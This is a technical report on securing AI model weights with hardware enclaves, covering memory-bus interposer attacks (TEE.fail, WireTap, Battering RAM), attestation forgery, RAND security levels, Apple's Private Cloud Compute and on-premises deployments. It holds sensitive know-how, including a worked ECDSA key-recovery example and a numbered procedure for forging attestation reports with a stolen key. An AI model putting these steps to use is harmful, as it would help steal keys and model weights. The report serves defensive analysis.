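The attack on Intel's enclaves targets ECDSA signatures. For each signature, the signing program picks a new secret number *k* and multiplies a public point *P* on an elliptic curve by it. To save time, the program splits *k* into short pieces and looks up the multiple of *P* for each piece in a small table.

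In a toy version, *k* has six bits and the program handles two at a time, so the table holds 0*P*, 1*P*, 2*P* and 3*P*. Suppose the program calculates each entry in one working slot in memory before copying it to the table, and later copies the entry it needs back into that slot. The attacker watches the slot:

| Stage | What the program writes to the slot | Ciphertext on the bus |
|---|---|---|
| Filling the table | 0*P* | A7 |
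| | 1*P* | 3C |
| | 2*P* | E1 |
| | 3*P* | 58 |
| Signing | Secret | E1 |
| | Secret | 58 |
| | Secret | 3C |

The program always fills the table in the same order, so the first four rows show which number each ciphertext stands for. The last three ciphertexts stand for 2, 3 and 1, or 10, 11 and 01 in binary. Joined in order, they give *k* = 101101, which is 45.

The rest is arithmetic. An ECDSA signature consists of two public numbers, *r* and *s*, which satisfy

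*sk* = *h* + *rd* (mod *n*)

where *h* comes from the message, *n* is a public constant and *d* is the private signing key. Take *n* = 61, *h* = 3, *r* = 7 and *s* = 23. Then *sk* is 23 × 45 = 1,035, which leaves a remainder of 59 when divided by 61. Subtracting 3 gives 56, and dividing by 7 gives *d* = 8. The attacker now has the signing key and never decrypted anything.

A realistic *k* has 256 bits. If the program processed four bits at a time, the attacker would need 64 observations and a dictionary of 16 entries. Chuang and colleagues extracted Intel's key from a single signing operation.

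With encryption that changed at every write, the last three ciphertexts in the toy example would match nothing in the dictionary. Careful programming can't replace such encryption. Cryptographic software often runs in constant time, taking the same steps whatever the secret is, but it still writes pieces of the secret to memory. The team extracted signing keys from the constant-time ECDSA code of OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, inside an AMD virtual machine. AMD had added ciphertext hiding to Zen 5 to counter earlier attacks of this kind. It stops a hostile hypervisor from reading the encrypted memory through software, but the interposer reads it from the wires.

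### A machine with no enclave that passes as one

The stolen Intel key matters far more than any one program's secrets because attestation for both SGX and TDX depends on it. Each processor has a Provisioning Certification Key, which Intel vouches for with a certificate. A small Intel enclave uses it to certify a second key, and that second key signs the attestation reports. Someone with the first key can do the following:

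1. Create a new report-signing key on any computer and certify it with the stolen key.
2. Wait for a model's owner to send a challenge.
3. Write a report that contains the challenge and the fingerprints of the approved software, and sign it.
4. Receive the model's decryption key from the owner, whose checks have all succeeded.
5. Decrypt the model in ordinary memory and copy it.

The fresh challenge doesn't prevent this attack, because an attacker with the stolen key can sign a new report every time. The team stole its key from a machine with "UpToDate" status, Intel's highest trust level. According to the Ethereum forum post, the team also forged a report with nonsensical measurements, and it still verified at that level.

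So an attacker can break one processor once instead of recovering 8 GB of weights through a dictionary. That processor doesn't have to be the one that runs the model.

The attack also undermines attestation for Nvidia's GPUs, which have their own confidential mode. Chuang and colleagues presented a genuine GPU report from another computer as their own. They used it against dstack, a toolkit for running software in TDX virtual machines, and passed Nvidia's check while running two applications without enclave protection, one of them a front end for a language model. They didn't steal a proprietary model, but they got past the attestation on which such a model's secrecy depends.

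Securing the attestation key wouldn't have protected Secret Network either. This blockchain runs private contracts in SGX and shares one master key among all its nodes. The team read one node's private key off the memory bus and used it to obtain the master key, without touching the attestation system. A company that sends the same model to every server is exposed in the same way.

### WireTap and Battering RAM

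Two attacks on older DDR4 servers had appeared a few weeks earlier. One of them, WireTap, came from Georgia Tech and Purdue, the universities behind *TEE.fail*, and works in much the same way. Its interposer is passive and also costs less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* adds that the researchers slowed the memory traffic to record it and obtained the attestation key within 45 minutes.

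Battering RAM, built by researchers at KU Leuven and Birmingham, is cheaper and more aggressive. KU Leuven puts the price of the interposer at under 50 euros. The device alters addresses so that two different ones lead to the same place in memory. Servers check for such duplicates when they start, but the interposer can behave normally during the check and create them afterwards. The attacker can then read and change an SGX enclave's data.

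| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Interposer | Records traffic | Redirects addresses | Records traffic |
| Cost | Under $1,000 | Under €50 | Under $1,000 |
| Result on Intel | SGX attestation key | Read and write access to SGX memory | Attestation key for SGX and TDX |

SecurityWeek reports that no software or firmware update can fix Battering RAM, and that the researchers published everything needed to build the device.

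### Whether the makers ever promised this protection

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) confirms the attack but announces no mitigations, because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel also excludes physical attacks, and replied that the research doesn't change this. In an earlier statement on WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel (2025) declined to issue a CVE, the usual public record of a vulnerability. It argued that AES-XTS encryption offers limited confidentiality, and no protection against alteration or replay, when the attacker has physical access to the hardware. Intel traces this position to *Supporting Intel SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (2021), by its engineers Johnson, Makaram and colleagues.

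The companies published their exclusions before anyone built these interposers, but those exclusions conflict with the Confidential Computing Consortium's position. The Consortium explicitly lists bus monitoring as in scope, so it isn't one of the grey areas left to the makers. The Consortium does exclude long or invasive attacks, but WireTap and TEE.fail don't fit that exclusion because they take minutes and don't involve opening any chips.

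Customers had reason to expect more protection than Intel and AMD offered. Chuang and colleagues found that many applications use enclaves to avoid trusting the server's operator. Schneier makes the same objection about physical access: "that's exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". His description fits how people use enclaves, but not what the chipmakers' documents cover.

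France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, described this mismatch on 1 October 2025, four weeks before TEE.fail appeared. Its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) notes that cloud providers often present the technology as equal to running the work on one's own premises, while the hardware makers exclude physical attacks. The paper distinguishes four attackers: another customer on the same server, a malicious administrator, someone with physical access, and the manufacturer or its suppliers. The makers' security targets leave out the last two. The paper advises users who fear targeted attacks by their provider to move to one they trust, or to use their own hardware with physical protection.

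ANSSI also found problems unrelated to interposers. No cloud service for confidential virtual machines let customers attest everything that runs from start-up onwards, because the provider supplies some of the early software and often doesn't release it for review. No server enclave had passed an evaluation under Common Criteria, the international certification scheme. ANSSI had certified other enclaves, but none that supported remote attestation of the code inside.

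### Attacks and fixes since October 2025

TEE.fail could extract Intel's keys because the enclave that holds them uses main memory. It didn't extract AMD's attestation key, which doesn't have this weakness. In May 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* used a different attack to obtain the seed from which AMD's older EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys. The attack first runs the attacker's code on the chip's security processor, then reads the seed by using flaws in the circuit that controls access to the fuses. It uses only software, so a locked server room wouldn't necessarily stop it.

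Intel's main technical defence is an optional integrity mode. The processor stores a 28-bit code with each 64-byte line of memory and checks the code when it reads the line back (Intel, 2026). A random alteration would pass about once in 268 million tries. Intel recommends the mode against the Battering RAM attack. The codes take up space otherwise used to correct memory errors, so the server becomes somewhat less reliable.

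This doesn't stop an attacker who only listens, because the data arrives unaltered and the check succeeds. Replay also seems possible. Intel calculates the code from the ciphertext, the address, a few status bits and a key, with no counter, so an old line restored with its old code should still pass. The security company Fortanix has told Intel about a potential attack with an interposer that can replay data.

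Programmers can protect small secrets themselves. A press report, quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier's post, credits the researchers with one method, which is to put a 64-bit counter beside every 64 bits of data so that no block repeats. This doubles the memory the data takes up, which is practical for a signing key but would make an 8 GB model grow to 16 GB. A server's operator also can't add the counters to Intel's own attestation enclave.

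A real fix needs new hardware. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the memory encryption with a microcode update. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (September 2026) judged that waiting for a robust hardware fix was not realistic and, like Intel, turned instead to certificates that show which organisation controls a server.

### What carries over to edge chips

None of the three interposer attacks targeted a phone, a camera or a medical device. How far they apply to such a device depends on where it keeps its memory.

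| Device | Where the memory is | Access for an interposer |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial computer with memory slots | Plug-in modules | Much as on a server |
| Embedded module such as a Jetson | Soldered beside the processor | Needs desoldering or fine probes |
| Many phones | Stacked on the processor | Needs separating and reconnecting the two chips |
| Microcontroller with internal memory | Inside the chip | No external bus |

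Stacked memory makes the attack harder, but nobody has published what it would cost. The history of server attacks is a reason not to rely on that difficulty, since the estimated cost stood at $170,000 for five years before a team using tweezers brought it below $1,000.

An attacker who managed to reach the memory bus of a TrustZone phone could read the model's weights without a dictionary of ciphertexts, because the weights cross the bus unencrypted. The replay protection in Apple's Secure Enclave would defeat an attacker who restores old data, but replay protection alone doesn't hide repeated ciphertexts from someone who reads the bus traffic.

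If chipmakers choose deterministic encryption for Arm CCA's realms, as Intel and AMD did for their enclaves, realms will probably leak in the same way. Nobody can test this on production hardware yet, so Sakurai had to use an emulator. Deterministic encryption may also spread to edge devices that do some of their computing inside the memory chips. *YAVIN* (2026), a design for such devices, notes that earlier proposals typically use AES-XTS too. Those proposals also have to send the encryption key to the memory over an untrusted bus.

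Even perfect encryption of the data would leave visible the memory addresses that Lee and colleagues recorded. A language model starts by looking up each token in a large table, and the address of each lookup could reveal the token. An attacker might therefore be able to read a user's prompt without decrypting anything, although the processor's caches would hide some of the lookups. Lee and colleagues didn't test Membuster on a language model.

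Designers of edge chips can avoid the most damaging part of TEE.fail by keeping the attestation key in dedicated hardware and out of external memory, as Tesla does with its root keys. This is easier than replacing the memory encryption. An interposer then has nothing to record when the device signs a report. The attacker would have to extract the key from inside the chip, using glitches or side channels, or be limited to what that one device has in memory.

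## What a secured facility adds

Intel and AMD leave defence against interposer attacks to whoever guards the server. The draft *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026) from MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, likewise leaves defence against probing and glitching to the cloud provider's site security. A guarded building keeps most attackers away from the hardware and gives the rest very little time with it.

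### Time and witnesses

Many attacks on edge devices took a long time to develop. Ledger's team worked on MediaTek's phone chip for about three months, and the BarraCUDA team recorded the emissions of one Jetson module for ten days. Someone who has bought a phone can take just as long. They can restart it thousands of times, and buy another if they ruin it, without setting off an alarm.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes a building that would deny attackers the time they need. The preliminary draft comes from a non-profit task force that includes engineers from AI companies, government security specialists and data-centre operators. It covers the most valuable AI models and borrows heavily from the US rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence.

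The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, normally without windows. Interlocking doors at each entrance stop an intruder from following an employee inside. Only staff with the highest of five internal clearances may enter without an escort, and two of them must always be present. Sensors cover the entry points and detect movement inside, and the site logs everything that escorted visitors do.

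Server logs can reveal an attack even if nobody sees the attacker. A glitch that succeeds once in 200 tries would typically cause about 200 unexplained restarts of the same server. On a phone, only the attacker would know about the restarts.

The site also has to control its hardware from the factory to disposal. The draft calls for buyers to test a sample of AI accelerators before accepting them, for example by checking that they reject unsigned firmware. Staff inspect critical parts before first use and periodically afterwards, using methods such as X-rays and electrical tests. Chipmakers have to guard against tampering during design and manufacture, because a back door in the chip could bypass every other protection. Disposal matters because discarded hardware can still hold secrets, such as the hospital passwords on second-hand infusion pumps.

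Guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if sensitive material is accessible, or within 15 if it is locked in approved containers. The WireTap attack took 45 minutes to obtain Intel's attestation key, so guards who arrived in five would probably interrupt a similar attack. But estimates for TEE.fail start at three minutes. An intruder might fit an interposer and leave before the guards arrived, so the guards need to check the servers as well as look for the intruder.

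Walls block electromagnetic emissions only if they are shielded. Horvath and colleagues picked up traces of a model's weights with an antenna one metre from a graphics card. The draft requires systems that run the protected models to be in shielded racks that cut a signal's power by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that, outside classified sites, current standards rarely recommend sufficient control of emissions, so an ordinary data centre may have little such protection.

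### RAND's five security levels

The draft's name refers to Security Level 5, the highest of five levels defined in *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024). RAND, a US research organisation, interviewed about 30 experts, listed 38 ways to attack a system that holds a model's weights, and set out the measures needed to defend against five increasingly capable classes of attacker.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Resources for one operation | Main physical measures it adds |
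|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | An ordinary cloud provider's data centre |
| SL2 | Professionals who attack opportunistically | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Guards, entry only with authorisation, a log of visitors |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million; insiders have less money but more access | Two locked doors or staffed checkpoints on every route, regular sweeps for intruders and hidden devices |
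| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their standard operations | 100 people, one year, $10 million | Guards and digital systems on every route, further approval even for two people together, no phones or laptops nearby |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Armed guards, nobody alone with the system, frequent checks for drill holes and replaced cables |

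Each level includes the measures of those below it. RAND offers the levels as benchmarks, not a formal standard. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The task force behind the newer draft wants AI companies to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029.

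By RAND's measure, many edge devices are cheap to attack. The equipment for an attack that cuts power to the RP2350 microcontroller's memory costs well under $1,000, which is within the budget of RAND's amateur attackers. Finding the attack took far more skill than those amateurs have, but its inventor has published the method.

RAND does not call for confidential computing until SL4, where it supplements the guards and locked doors. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was an important next step, and RAND attaches four conditions to its use:

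- The enclave has to resist physical attacks.
- It creates the key that encrypts the weights and never releases it.
- It runs only signed code that auditors have checked in advance.
- That code can output the model's answers, but not the weights or the key.

GPU enclaves did not meet the first condition in 2024. Two years later, Thiergart and colleagues report that the makers of commercial accelerators still do not claim to protect against physical attacks. They also report that Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs depend on an enclave in the main processor to isolate their memory, so compromising that processor could expose the GPU too. The facility therefore has to provide the physical protection that the enclave lacks.

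For SL5, RAND suggests a new kind of device that would hold the whole model, not just its key, inside an enclave in a tamper-proof case. The device would answer queries and allow limited fine-tuning but have no way to output the weights. RAND knew of no such device. RAND also asks for the case to meet "Security Level 6" of FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic hardware, but that standard has only four levels, so nobody could certify the case as specified.

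### A cable too slow for theft

A facility can also limit how fast data leaves. At SL4, RAND recommends using hardware, such as a cable with limited bandwidth, to cap the site's total yearly output at perhaps 5% of the size of the weights. Stealing a complete copy over that connection would then take 20 years, even if the thief controlled every server inside.

A thief may not need a complete copy. If the weights use 16 bits each, a 4-bit version is a quarter of the size and may still work well. Stealing that version would take five years. RAND recommends assuming that a useful copy is at most a tenth of the full size, which brings the time down to two years.

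The cap also restricts legitimate answers. For a 1 TB model, 5% a year is 50 GB, or about 1,600 bytes a second. At roughly four bytes per token, the whole site could send out only about 400 tokens a second, which is very little for a popular service. Some of RAND's experts considered the cap incredibly useful and easy to live with, while others thought it would be ineffective and severely harm normal use.

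For a 1.5 GB phone model, the same percentage would allow about one token every two seconds, so small models are hard to protect this way even in a guarded building. On a phone, the limit would be pointless because the attacker already has the encrypted weights and doesn't need to send them anywhere.

RAND's later guide, *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, advises organisations to store weights on "secure servers, not local devices". RAND's SL2 already included this rule, with laptops as its example of local devices, so the advice is probably meant to prevent stray copies inside a company. Taken literally, it would rule out putting any model on a phone, and a company that put one there could not meet even SL2 for those weights. The company may reasonably decide that it doesn't need to, because RAND's levels are for models whose weights are critical to secure, and the weights of many phone models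 are not.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) combines enclaves with a secured facility. It handles AI requests that are too demanding for the model on the user's device. When Apple introduced it in 2024, it ran only on servers with Apple's own chips.

Apple starts protecting its servers in the factory, where it inventories each server's components, photographs them at high resolution, then seals the case and activates a tamper switch. When the server reaches the data centre, several Apple teams check it again and compare records from independent sources while an outside observer watches. The server gets a certificate for keys tied to its Secure Enclave only after these checks.

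In the announcement that ComputerBase quotes, Apple promises to publish all PCC software and to record the code's measurements in a public log that nobody can alter unnoticed. A user's device sends data only to servers that can attest to running software listed in that log. Apple could still write bad software, but it would have to publish that software where researchers could find it.

The last part of the design stops anyone from steering a chosen person's requests to a particular server. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how this works:

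1. The device proves that it may use the service with a single-use credential that doesn't identify the user.
2. A relay run by another company hides the device's network address.
3. Apple's load balancer, which distributes the work, suggests a small group of servers without knowing whose request it is handling.
4. The device checks those servers' certificates and software, then encrypts the request so that only they can read it.

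Suppose an attacker has compromised one server out of 10,000. If they could steer a politician's requests to that server, the attacker could read all of them. If each request instead goes to a random group of ten servers, the compromised server can read only one request in a thousand, and the attacker can't choose whose. To target the politician, they would have to compromise far more servers, which somebody would be more likely to notice.

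Outsiders can inspect the published software, but they can't watch Apple's staff handle the servers, so Apple commissions an independent audit of the system that prepares PCC servers for use. The report (Apple, 2026) covers May 2025 to April 2026. Such an audit gives reasonable assurance that the company followed its own procedures during that period, but it doesn't measure how well a server would resist an interposer.

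Apple has since extended PCC to buildings it doesn't own. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a version on Google Cloud that uses Intel processors with TDX, Nvidia GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. Apple says it doesn't rely on confidential computing alone there. It also keeps a ledger of all the Google hardware in the service, which nobody can alter without detection. For parts that could leak users' data if compromised, attestation depends on at least two roots of trust (the hardware components used to verify the software) from independent vendors. An attacker with a stolen Intel key should therefore still fail the check unless they also defeat the other vendor's chip. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview.

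Google's own service, Private AI Compute, announced in November 2025, does a similar job for features on its Pixel phones. It runs Gemini models, and the phone uses attestation to check the servers before it sends data. Google designs the accelerators, writes the software and runs the buildings. Apple has similar control over the original PCC, but the version on Google Cloud divides the work among several companies. This would make an attack from inside any one company harder, but it also increases the number of companies whose mistakes could weaken security.

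Apple and Google promise to protect users' data in these services, but they don't make the same promise about the model weights. The inspections and tamper switches should also make the weights harder to steal, but both companies can still access their own models in other ways.

### Proving where a server is

Users of PCC know which companies run the servers. Customers of other services often can't tell from an attestation report who runs them, and since TEE.fail they also have to consider that someone may have signed the report with a stolen key.

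A list of approved processors would limit the damage. Rezabek and colleagues proposed this before TEE.fail appeared, using an identifier unique to each Intel processor. The cloud provider publishes the identifiers of its processors, and the customer checks that the attestation report contains one of them. An attacker who extracts a key from a second-hand server at home then gains little, because that processor isn't on the list and the listed ones are in the provider's guarded facility.

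The attacker could also extract the key before the processor enters the building or after it leaves. The provider therefore has to know where its processors have been, and remove each one from the list when it retires the server. Customers have to check again whenever the provider moves their virtual machine to other hardware. The provider could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the processor is on the list without revealing which one it is.

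Two later projects develop the idea. Proof of Cloud is an alliance, formed after TEE.fail, whose members check where servers are and keep a shared public list of the servers' identifiers. Data-centre execution assurance, a design from some of the same researchers as the original proposal, adds evidence from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that the cloud provider can vouch for. The design ties the TPM's report to the enclave's, so an attacker can't combine a genuine report from a data centre with an enclave somewhere else.

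| Method | What it shows | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's own list | The report comes from a processor that the provider claims as its own | The provider is honest and keeps the list up to date |
| Proof of Cloud | Alliance members have linked the processor to a particular facility | They checked properly, and nobody has moved it since |
| Data-centre execution assurance | The enclave and a TPM that the provider vouches for are on the same machine | The provider vouches only for its own machines and protects them physically |

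These methods let customers learn whom they are trusting, but none shows that the guards are competent or the technicians honest. Rezabek and colleagues acknowledge that customers would still depend on the provider to prevent physical attacks.

A mobile device can't use these methods, even if it has a unique identifier. A manufacturer could list every phone it has sold, but that would show only that the phone is genuine. A location reading doesn't help much either, because an attacker could fake the satellite signals, and even an accurate reading would often show that the phone is in the attacker's home. Fixed equipment is a partial exception. A factory could list the computers in its locked control room, as long as somebody regularly checked they were still there.

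### Insiders

A secured facility keeps strangers out, but the people allowed inside can become a threat. RAND's experts estimated that a capable crime syndicate would have a 60 to 80% chance of getting closer to the weights by bribing someone, and the same chance by extorting someone. For a state's top-priority operation, the estimate was above 80%. These estimates are for a typical technology company with only SL1 security, so the chances should be lower at a better-protected company.

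RAND describes how recruiters can tailor a false identity to an employee's beliefs. For example, someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast might agree to help a campaign that claims to want to slow it down.

RAND's main measure at SL3 is to reduce the number of people with access to the weights. It would allow at most 50 people to work with them directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 to make copies. Some experts wanted to limit all access to a few dozen people, while others considered this unnecessary or impractical.

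Suppose an adversary has a 1% chance each year of recruiting any particular person with access.

| People with access | Chance of at least one recruit | Chance of at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 1.7% |
| 50 | 39% | 8.9% |
| 100 | 63% | 26% |

The middle column gives the risk if one person can steal the weights alone. Requiring two people to approve every copy reduces it to roughly the figure in the last column. The calculation treats each recruitment as independent, which is optimistic because the first recruit could help find a second. Background checks should lower the 1%, but Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet staff well enough to resist the most capable states, and suggest that governments may have to help.

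Enclaves are particularly useful against insiders. An administrator who wants to copy a model from an enclave would usually need to touch the hardware, and the building's cameras and two-person rule make that risky. A company can also give physical access and control of the operating system to different people, so that no one person could carry out an attack like TEE.fail.

The separation works only if the operator enforces it. MITRE's threat model includes a malicious insider at the cloud provider who controls all the software outside the enclave, yet it relies on the same provider to prevent physical attacks. If the whole company is hostile, or a government coerces it, the guards may let the attacker in.

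### A larger prize in one place

A large data centre may hold a company's best model and process requests from millions of people. In its original account of Private Cloud Compute (PCC), Apple argues for keeping data on users' devices, where it is "not subject to any centralized point of attack". For personal data, a well-designed phone can be safer than a server, even though the server is much harder to reach physically. PCC reduces this difference in safety by not keeping the data after answering a request.

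A good facility would protect weights better than a phone does, because breaking into one phone can expose a model that millions of phones share. But the model on a phone is usually much smaller and less valuable. If a model worth $2 million is certain to leak from a phone within a year, its owner loses $2 million. If a model worth $1 billion has a 1% chance of being stolen from a data centre in the same year, the expected loss is $10 million. A company might therefore accept weak protection for the model on the phone and still need stronger protection at its data centre.

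A server that answers the public also has to be online, which gives attackers a way in that avoids the guards. In 2024, RAND did not think it feasible to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state using standard products and practices. Its SL5 benchmark allows outside connections to the isolated network only for critical production work. The newer draft prohibits all external connections, which suits a company's internal research but not a service for phone users.

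Finally, users of a remote model depend on its operator to keep it running. MITRE notes that confidential computing can't stop the operator from switching off a virtual machine or cutting its connection. A heart monitor that runs its own model keeps working in either case.

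## Large proprietary models on customers' own servers

Some customers need a large model to keep working when the internet connection fails, or aren't allowed to send their data to another company. A hospital or factory can download an open model to its own server, but the developer of a closed model has a good reason not to allow this, because the customer could copy the weights. A reference architecture from NVIDIA, last updated in June 2026, proposes that the customer run the server while an enclave hides the weights. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the design argues that confidential computing protects both the developer's model and the customer's data, whereas a cloud service protects only the model and open weights protect only the data.

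### From the developer to the customer's GPU

The enclave is a confidential virtual machine, protected by Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. The GPU needs a confidential mode of its own. NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* and NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describe most of the weights' journey:

1. The developer builds a disk image for the virtual machine. It contains the software that runs the model, the attestation software, the GPU libraries and little else, and it doesn't allow remote login.
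2. The developer encrypts the weights. The key goes into a key manager on the customer's premises, along with a policy that lists the hardware and software allowed to receive it.
3. The customer stores the encrypted weights and starts the virtual machine. The server measures each part of the boot software, including the kernel and drivers.
4. The GPU driver in the virtual machine and the GPU's firmware agree on a secret session key.
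5. A verifier sends a fresh challenge. The virtual machine returns signed evidence about the processor, the GPU and its own software, all tied to that challenge.
6. If the evidence matches the policy, the key manager sends the model's key to the virtual machine over a secure channel.
7. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in its protected memory and encrypts them again for the transfer to the GPU, which decrypts them in its own protected memory.
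8. The model starts answering requests. The developer doesn't see the questions or the answers.

Data sent to the GPU is better encrypted than data in the server's main memory. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that each message uses a new starting value, so repeated data looks different every time. The GPU also rejects old messages that an attacker sends again. In servers with eight of Nvidia's older Hopper GPUs, data passing between the GPUs is unencrypted, but the newer Blackwell GPUs encrypt it.

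NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* describes a tested version of the design that uses key-management software from Fortanix and a Dell server with eight Blackwell GPUs. The GPUs' combined memory of about 760 GiB could hold roughly 400 billion 16-bit weights if nothing else needed the space. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, protected models run at up to 98% of their normal speed. However, NVIDIA's *Limitations and Open Questions* notes that the developer has to maintain a whole operating-system image, and that customers who want to spread the work over many servers must build their own tools.

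### What the threat model excludes

The design should stop an administrator from reading the virtual machine's memory and a thief from copying usable weights off the disk. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists what it doesn't protect against:

- physical attacks and side channels
- flaws in the software that runs the model
- a malicious image from the model's developer
- an application that records the customer's data
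- a compromised administrator of the attestation or key-release service
- a customer who switches off the server or blocks its network.

According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, Nvidia aimed in August 2025 to protect against interposers on the memory bus and the GPU connection, and excluded only "sophisticated" physical attacks. Two months later, TEE.fail showed that a cheap interposer could extract secrets from enclaves on current servers. Nvidia relies on Intel and AMD to encrypt the main memory, so it couldn't have met its goal alone. Its 2026 threat model excludes physical attacks without distinguishing basic ones from sophisticated ones.

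The Dell server uses AMD EPYC 9555 processors. The TEE.fail attack extracted signing keys from processors of the same generation, Zen 5. A similar method might reveal the private key that protects the secure channel in step 6, and an attacker who had recorded the exchange could then decrypt the model's key.

Guards can make up for this exclusion in a cloud company's data centre, but they can't be relied on to protect a model on a customer's own servers, because the customer employs them and may be the attacker.

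### Who can read the code and who keeps the key

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, recommends putting only a generic loader in the enclave. The loader decrypts and runs a model but contains no secrets, so the developer can publish its source code. Each party can then compile the source and check that the result matches the finished program. This requires a reproducible build, which always produces exactly the same file from the same source.

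NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* asks for less openness. It describes the virtual machine's image as encrypted, and its threat model treats source review and reproducible builds as extra measures for high-assurance deployments. A hospital that can't inspect the image has to trust the developer with its patients' data or rely on network controls to stop the image from sending that data out.

The two designs also differ on where to keep the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places:

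| Location of the key manager | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider's key service | Easy to use, and may already support enclaves | Someone who takes over the developer's cloud account can change the policy |
| Developer's own machine | Cloud provider can't change the policy | Needs a network connection and careful engineering |
| Inside the enclave | Key never leaves the enclave | Hard to build, as some enclaves have no permanent storage |

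They warn that the developer loses the promised protection if anyone else controls the key manager and only software policies restrict its use. Nvidia's on-site key manager comes close to this arrangement. The developer controls the policy, but a customer who broke into the key manager could take the key and decrypt the weights already on the premises. The key would be much safer in a hardware security module that only the developer can administer. For models that need RAND's top two security levels, Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that the key manager has to be inside the enclave.

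Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (September 2026) focuses more on what the enclave loads. Attestation can show that approved software is running, but that software could still load a tampered model, so Microsoft also wants evidence of where and how each file was built. It treats key release as a renewable lease that ends when the server can no longer show that it is in an approved state. Microsoft relies on physical controls for anything that attestation can't measure.

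The Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard from the confidential computing company OPAQUE, lets a developer write machine-checkable conditions for decrypting a model. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an exchange similar to Nvidia's. The workload's attestation report includes a transport key, and the key broker encrypts the model's key so that only the holder of that transport key can read it.

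The public demonstration runs the broker and the workload in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic attestation evidence and a placeholder for the model's key. The standard's 91 tests also use synthetic certificates, and they skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. They can find mistakes in the protocol's logic, but they don't measure how well the hardware resists an attack. OPAQUE reports that it also ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. Those runs are better evidence that the protocol works with real chips, though a model is easier to protect in a cloud data centre than in a customer's server room.

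### Closed models already on customers' premises

Google is the clearest example of a developer that ships a large closed model to customers' own servers. In 2025, TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* described Gemini as the first proprietary frontier model that customers would be able to run on their premises. At the time, Anthropic and OpenAI did not offer this for their latest models.

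That August, Google made Gemini generally available for air-gapped sites, which have no connection to outside networks, and released a preview for connected sites. Early customers included Singapore's government technology agency and the Japanese telecoms company KDDI, according to SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers*. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the platform supported confidential computing on CPUs and GPUs.

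By April 2026, the cloud company Cirrascale was offering Gemini for both kinds of site. *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server*, a repost of a VentureBeat article, quotes Cirrascale's chief executive as saying that the hardware belongs to Cirrascale or the customer, not Google.

Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API* says customers can run Gemini at connected sites on their "own hardware", inside confidential virtual machines. But Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* calls the hardware "Google-managed". Both could be true if the customer owns a server that Google administers. Google would then have more control over the server than Nvidia's design gives a developer.

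Google Cloud says this version needs a constant internet connection for attestation, which uses Intel's SGX services. TEE.fail extracted an attestation key from that system, so a forged report might pass unless Google also checks which server it comes from. An air-gapped site can't contact Google, so it has to do any checking locally.

Smaller developers use the same approach. NVIDIA names SpaceXAI, which works with Dell to protect models on customers' premises, and Deepgram, which uses Fortanix's software to protect the weights of its voice models.

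### What key release cannot do

An air-gapped server can't get a decryption key from the developer when it starts, so the key has to be kept on site. It might be in a local key manager, or encrypted so that only the server's processor can decrypt it. Either way, an attacker at the site has both the encrypted weights and the hardware that can unlock them, and the developer can't refuse to release the key.

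The site also needs local copies of the data for checking attestation reports, such as lists of revoked certificates. If a chipmaker revokes a certificate, an air-gapped site will keep accepting it until someone brings a new list. Having the lists expire after a week could shorten this delay, but a late delivery could then stop the model from starting. In NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests*, expired data makes attestation fail before the server gets the key. Microsoft accepts that disconnected sites can't rely on live revocation and recommends postponing risky operations if the hardware can't provide acceptable evidence.

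An attacker with a stolen attestation key can forge a report that contains their own transport key. The broker then encrypts the model key with that transport key, so the attacker can decrypt it. Pogorelec points out that the broker can't tell from a valid signature whether someone has stolen the signing key, and OPAQUE doesn't claim to have solved this problem.

A list of approved processors helps here, as it does in a data centre. If it contains only the processors in the hospital's server, the attacker has to extract the key from one of them.

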